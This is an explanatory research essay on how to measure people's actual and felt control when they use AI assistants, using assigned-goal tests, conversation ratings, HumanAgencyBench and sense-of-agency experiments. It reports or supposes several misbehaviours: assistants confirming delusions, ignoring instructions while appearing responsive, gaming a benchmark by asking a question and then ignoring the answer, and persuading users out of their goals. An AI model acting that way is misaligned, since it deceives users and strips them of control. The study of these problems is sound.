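A person controls an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something else. An experimenter can check this by changing what the person wants or chooses, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the outcome changes to match. Observing ordinary use isn't enough. If 90% of travellers want the cheapest ticket, an assistant that ignores its users and always books it will satisfy 90% of them.

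### A test with assigned goals

Suppose an assistant books trips, and eight trips are equally easy to book. An experimenter could test the participants' control as follows:

1. Restore the booking site and the assistant to the same saved state before each trial, so that the assistant remembers nothing from earlier ones.
2. Pick one of the eight trips at random and tell only the participant.
3. Give the participant ten minutes to get that trip booked with the assistant's help.
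4. Have a program record which trip, if any, the assistant booked.
5. Repeat this with many participants and several different assistants.

The estimator scores the same starting state without seeing the assigned goals. The assistant can learn the goal only from what the participant says and does. If it knew the goal in advance, it could book the right trip without any input from the participant, and the test would measure the assistant's competence instead of the participant's control. In this test, an assistant that always books the cheapest ticket succeeds in only one trial in eight.

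Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts success rates into bits. With k equally likely goals and a success rate of p, the outcome carries at least

log₂ k − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(k − 1)

bits of information about the goal, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For eight goals, a success rate of 90% implies at least 2.25 bits, 50% implies 0.60 bits and 12.5% implies none. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed, information about the goal can't exceed the person's empowerment. An estimator of closed-loop empowerment that returned 1 bit for participants who succeed 90% of the time would therefore be too low, provided it used the same outcomes and horizon.

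An estimate above 2.25 bits could be correct, because participants may have options that the experimenter never assigned. An estimate of effective empowerment could correctly be lower, because people who nearly always want the cheapest ticket seldom use their other options. The check is more direct for goal-attainment power, which predicts a success rate for each goal. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, participants who attain each of the eight goals 90% of the time have log₂(8 × 0.9²), or 2.70 bits, of power over those goals.

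An assistant needs an estimator that ranks situations correctly, so the test should also check whether success rates are higher when scores are higher. The experimenter should design some assistants to make the score misleading, for example with a keystroke log or secretly swapped button labels. Smaller differences in success take more trials to detect, and a drop from 90% to 80% would take about 200 independent trials with each assistant, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection.

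The test suits tasks that a program can check and an experimenter can reset, so it can't cover a goal like leaving a marriage. Participants may also try less hard for an assigned goal than for their own.

Neither of the main experiments in which people used an assistant trained for empowerment made this comparison. The Lunar Lander study hid the landing site from the copilot but didn't check whether the empowerment score predicted success across situations, and the coding study didn't vary what participants wanted. Song and colleagues found correlations between empowerment and task reward, but in AI agents, not people. Studies of human-computer interaction often give participants targets to reach, so a suitable test may already exist under another name.

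### Conversations and benchmark scores

Researchers have also studied human agency by having language models rate conversations, without estimating mutual information. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for three kinds of risk. In reality distortion, the assistant may give someone false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. In value judgement distortion, the person hands moral judgements to the assistant. In action distortion, they hand over decisions or actions that should express their values.

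One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The middle column below gives the rates of severe risk from Anthropic's summary of the research. The last column gives how often conversations contained signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret about a message the assistant had written.

| Kind of distortion | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
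|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. The researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people hadn't rated "severe". Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as precise.

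They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users generally rated riskier conversations more highly, but approval was below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

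These ratings can't be converted into bits of control, because a transcript doesn't show what would have happened if the person had asked for something else. The researchers also don't define disempowerment as a lack of options. They write that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation by understanding it and acting on their own values, though the same prisoner would have little empowerment in the information-theoretic sense. Someone with many options and many false beliefs could have high capacity but still count as disempowered.

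In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested assistants with simulated requests instead of real conversations. They chose six behaviours they thought supported human agency and used GPT-4.1 to write and select 500 requests for each. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. The table shows average scores across 25 models, all released in 2025 or earlier.

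| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual preference | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
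| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as a partner or close friend | 33.0% |

A model that did well on one behaviour could do badly on another. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models didn't always score higher. Some versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

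To check the grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while the typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. So o3 was closer to the average opinion than most individuals were, but people disagreed widely about which replies support agency.

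Each test ends after one reply, so the benchmark doesn't measure what the user can bring about. An assistant could get a full score by asking which of eight dates a user prefers, then book the same date whatever the answer, leaving the user no control over the date. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise.

### Whether people seek empowerment

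People's choices might offer another check, if people prefer situations that give them more control. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements in pairs to discover up to 720 in total. For example, combining clay with life makes a human.

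The researchers define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can lead to, which is 83 for "human" and one for "alien". This is a count of possibilities rather than a channel capacity in bits. They also assume the player already has every other element to combine with it.

Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and part of the game's rules to approximate what players might expect. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried. Predicted empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38 in their statistical model, compared with 0.22 for a tendency to try rarely used elements. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering an element that made many others possible.

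Part of the effect arises because only successful combinations produce anything, so a player who only wants to succeed will also tend to choose empowering ones. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient was 0.08, still clearly above zero. A tendency to reuse recent elements had a much larger coefficient of 1.76, partly because the game leaves those elements in the play area after a failed attempt.

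Brändle and colleagues repeated the analysis with 97 people who played a simplified version, and again found that they favoured empowering combinations. Another 98 people, who played a game with the same rules but scrambled pictures and uninformative names, showed no such preference, although the elements led to just as many others as before. The researchers acknowledge that other strategies, such as choosing a particular element as a goal, might also explain how people play.

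This is evidence about what people seek, not about whether an estimator is accurate. In the scrambled game, both groups had the same options but only one could foresee them, so people's choices are a poor guide to the options they have.

### Felt control and actual control

Asking people whether they feel in control is much easier than assigning them goals. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, and it can be wrong: people can feel control they don't have, or fail to feel control they do have. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an experimenter's arms reached through a smock in place of the participant's own. Participants who heard instructions previewing the arms' movements reported some control over them, although they had none.

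One theory of such errors, the comparator model, is that people compare the result they expected with the one they got, and feel less in control when the two differ. If so, an assistant that correctly guesses what people want can make them feel in control while ignoring their instructions. The 90% of travellers who want the cheapest ticket would think the assistant that always books it was responding to them.

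Didion and colleagues ran an online experiment in which we know how much control each player had. They analyzed data from 47 people who played a game in which a character moves left or right to gain or lose points. In one condition, players chose the direction with an arrow key, and the computer announced it aloud and moved the character that way. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. Players therefore had 1 bit of control over the direction in the first condition and none in the second.

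The researchers measured the sense of agency in two ways. The implicit measure relies on people's tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were. Players' estimates of the time intervals did not differ significantly between the two conditions. When the researchers asked players directly how far they had caused the movement, most answers were high for the arrow keys and low for the space bar. In this game, only the direct answers reflected the difference in actual control.

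The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the implicit feeling was identical, and a simple game is very different from supervising an AI agent. The researchers' conclusion that players felt no implicit agency over the character's movement is also less certain, because they analysed errors in the players' estimates after fitting a statistical model, and what remains after such a fit generally averages about zero. The result shows that players' estimates shortened the interval before the announcement more than the one before the movement, but not that players felt no agency over the movement.

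In other tasks, people notice when automation takes over. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The arm moved in the direction of

α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command.

At α = 0, the person steered alone, and at α = 1, the joystick affected only whether the arm moved and how fast. As α increased, people performed better but felt less in control. Their actual influence over the arm's direction also decreased, so here felt control and actual control both fell. Because the robot already knew which object was the target, the better performance was not evidence that people had more control.

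Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring part of the sense of agency by measuring the angle between the person's command and the one the arm carries out. If the person pushes forwards and the robot's command is equally strong and to the left, the angle is 18° at α = 0.25 and 72° at α = 0.75. But if both aim in the same direction, the angle is zero even at α = 1, when the person can't change the arm's direction. The measure would show the loss of control only once the person tried to move in a different direction.

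Assistance with writing can also make people feel less in control. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), participants reported less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI system's questions than when they wrote without AI or wrote their own prompts for it. Judging by the published statistics, the sample was only 12 people. The ratings also don't show whether participants were less able to say what they wanted or only felt that way.

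People can also succeed more often without a clear increase in how much control they feel, as happened with the Lunar Lander copilot. Automation doesn't always reduce the sense of agency, though, and Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which that sense increased.

### When the measures disagree

An experimenter who collected estimates, success rates and ratings for the same assistant could learn something from each mismatch.

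| Result | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| High estimate, low success | The estimate counts effects that people can't use or don't understand |
| Low estimate, high success | The estimator misses some actions or outcomes, or undervalues abilities that people rarely use |
| High success, low felt control | The assistant follows instructions but behaves in ways people don't expect |
| Low success, high felt control in everyday use | The assistant usually guesses what people want but doesn't respond when they want something else |

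Agreement is harder to interpret, because an easy task can raise success, felt control and the estimate together. One solution is to compare two versions of the booking assistant that are equally skilled and busy. The first follows the participant's instructions, and the second follows instructions recorded from someone else with an independently assigned goal. Participants using the second version have no control over the booking and should succeed only about one time in eight. If the estimate and people's considered judgements also fall sharply, both reflect control and not just task difficulty.

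Even an estimator that passed this test could miss persuasion, because the experimenter supplies the goals. An assistant might book every assigned trip correctly but, in everyday use, talk people out of trips they wanted before they ask to book them. Sharma and colleagues' categories are better suited to detecting that problem. Interviewing people before and after they use the assistant could also show whether their goals had changed.
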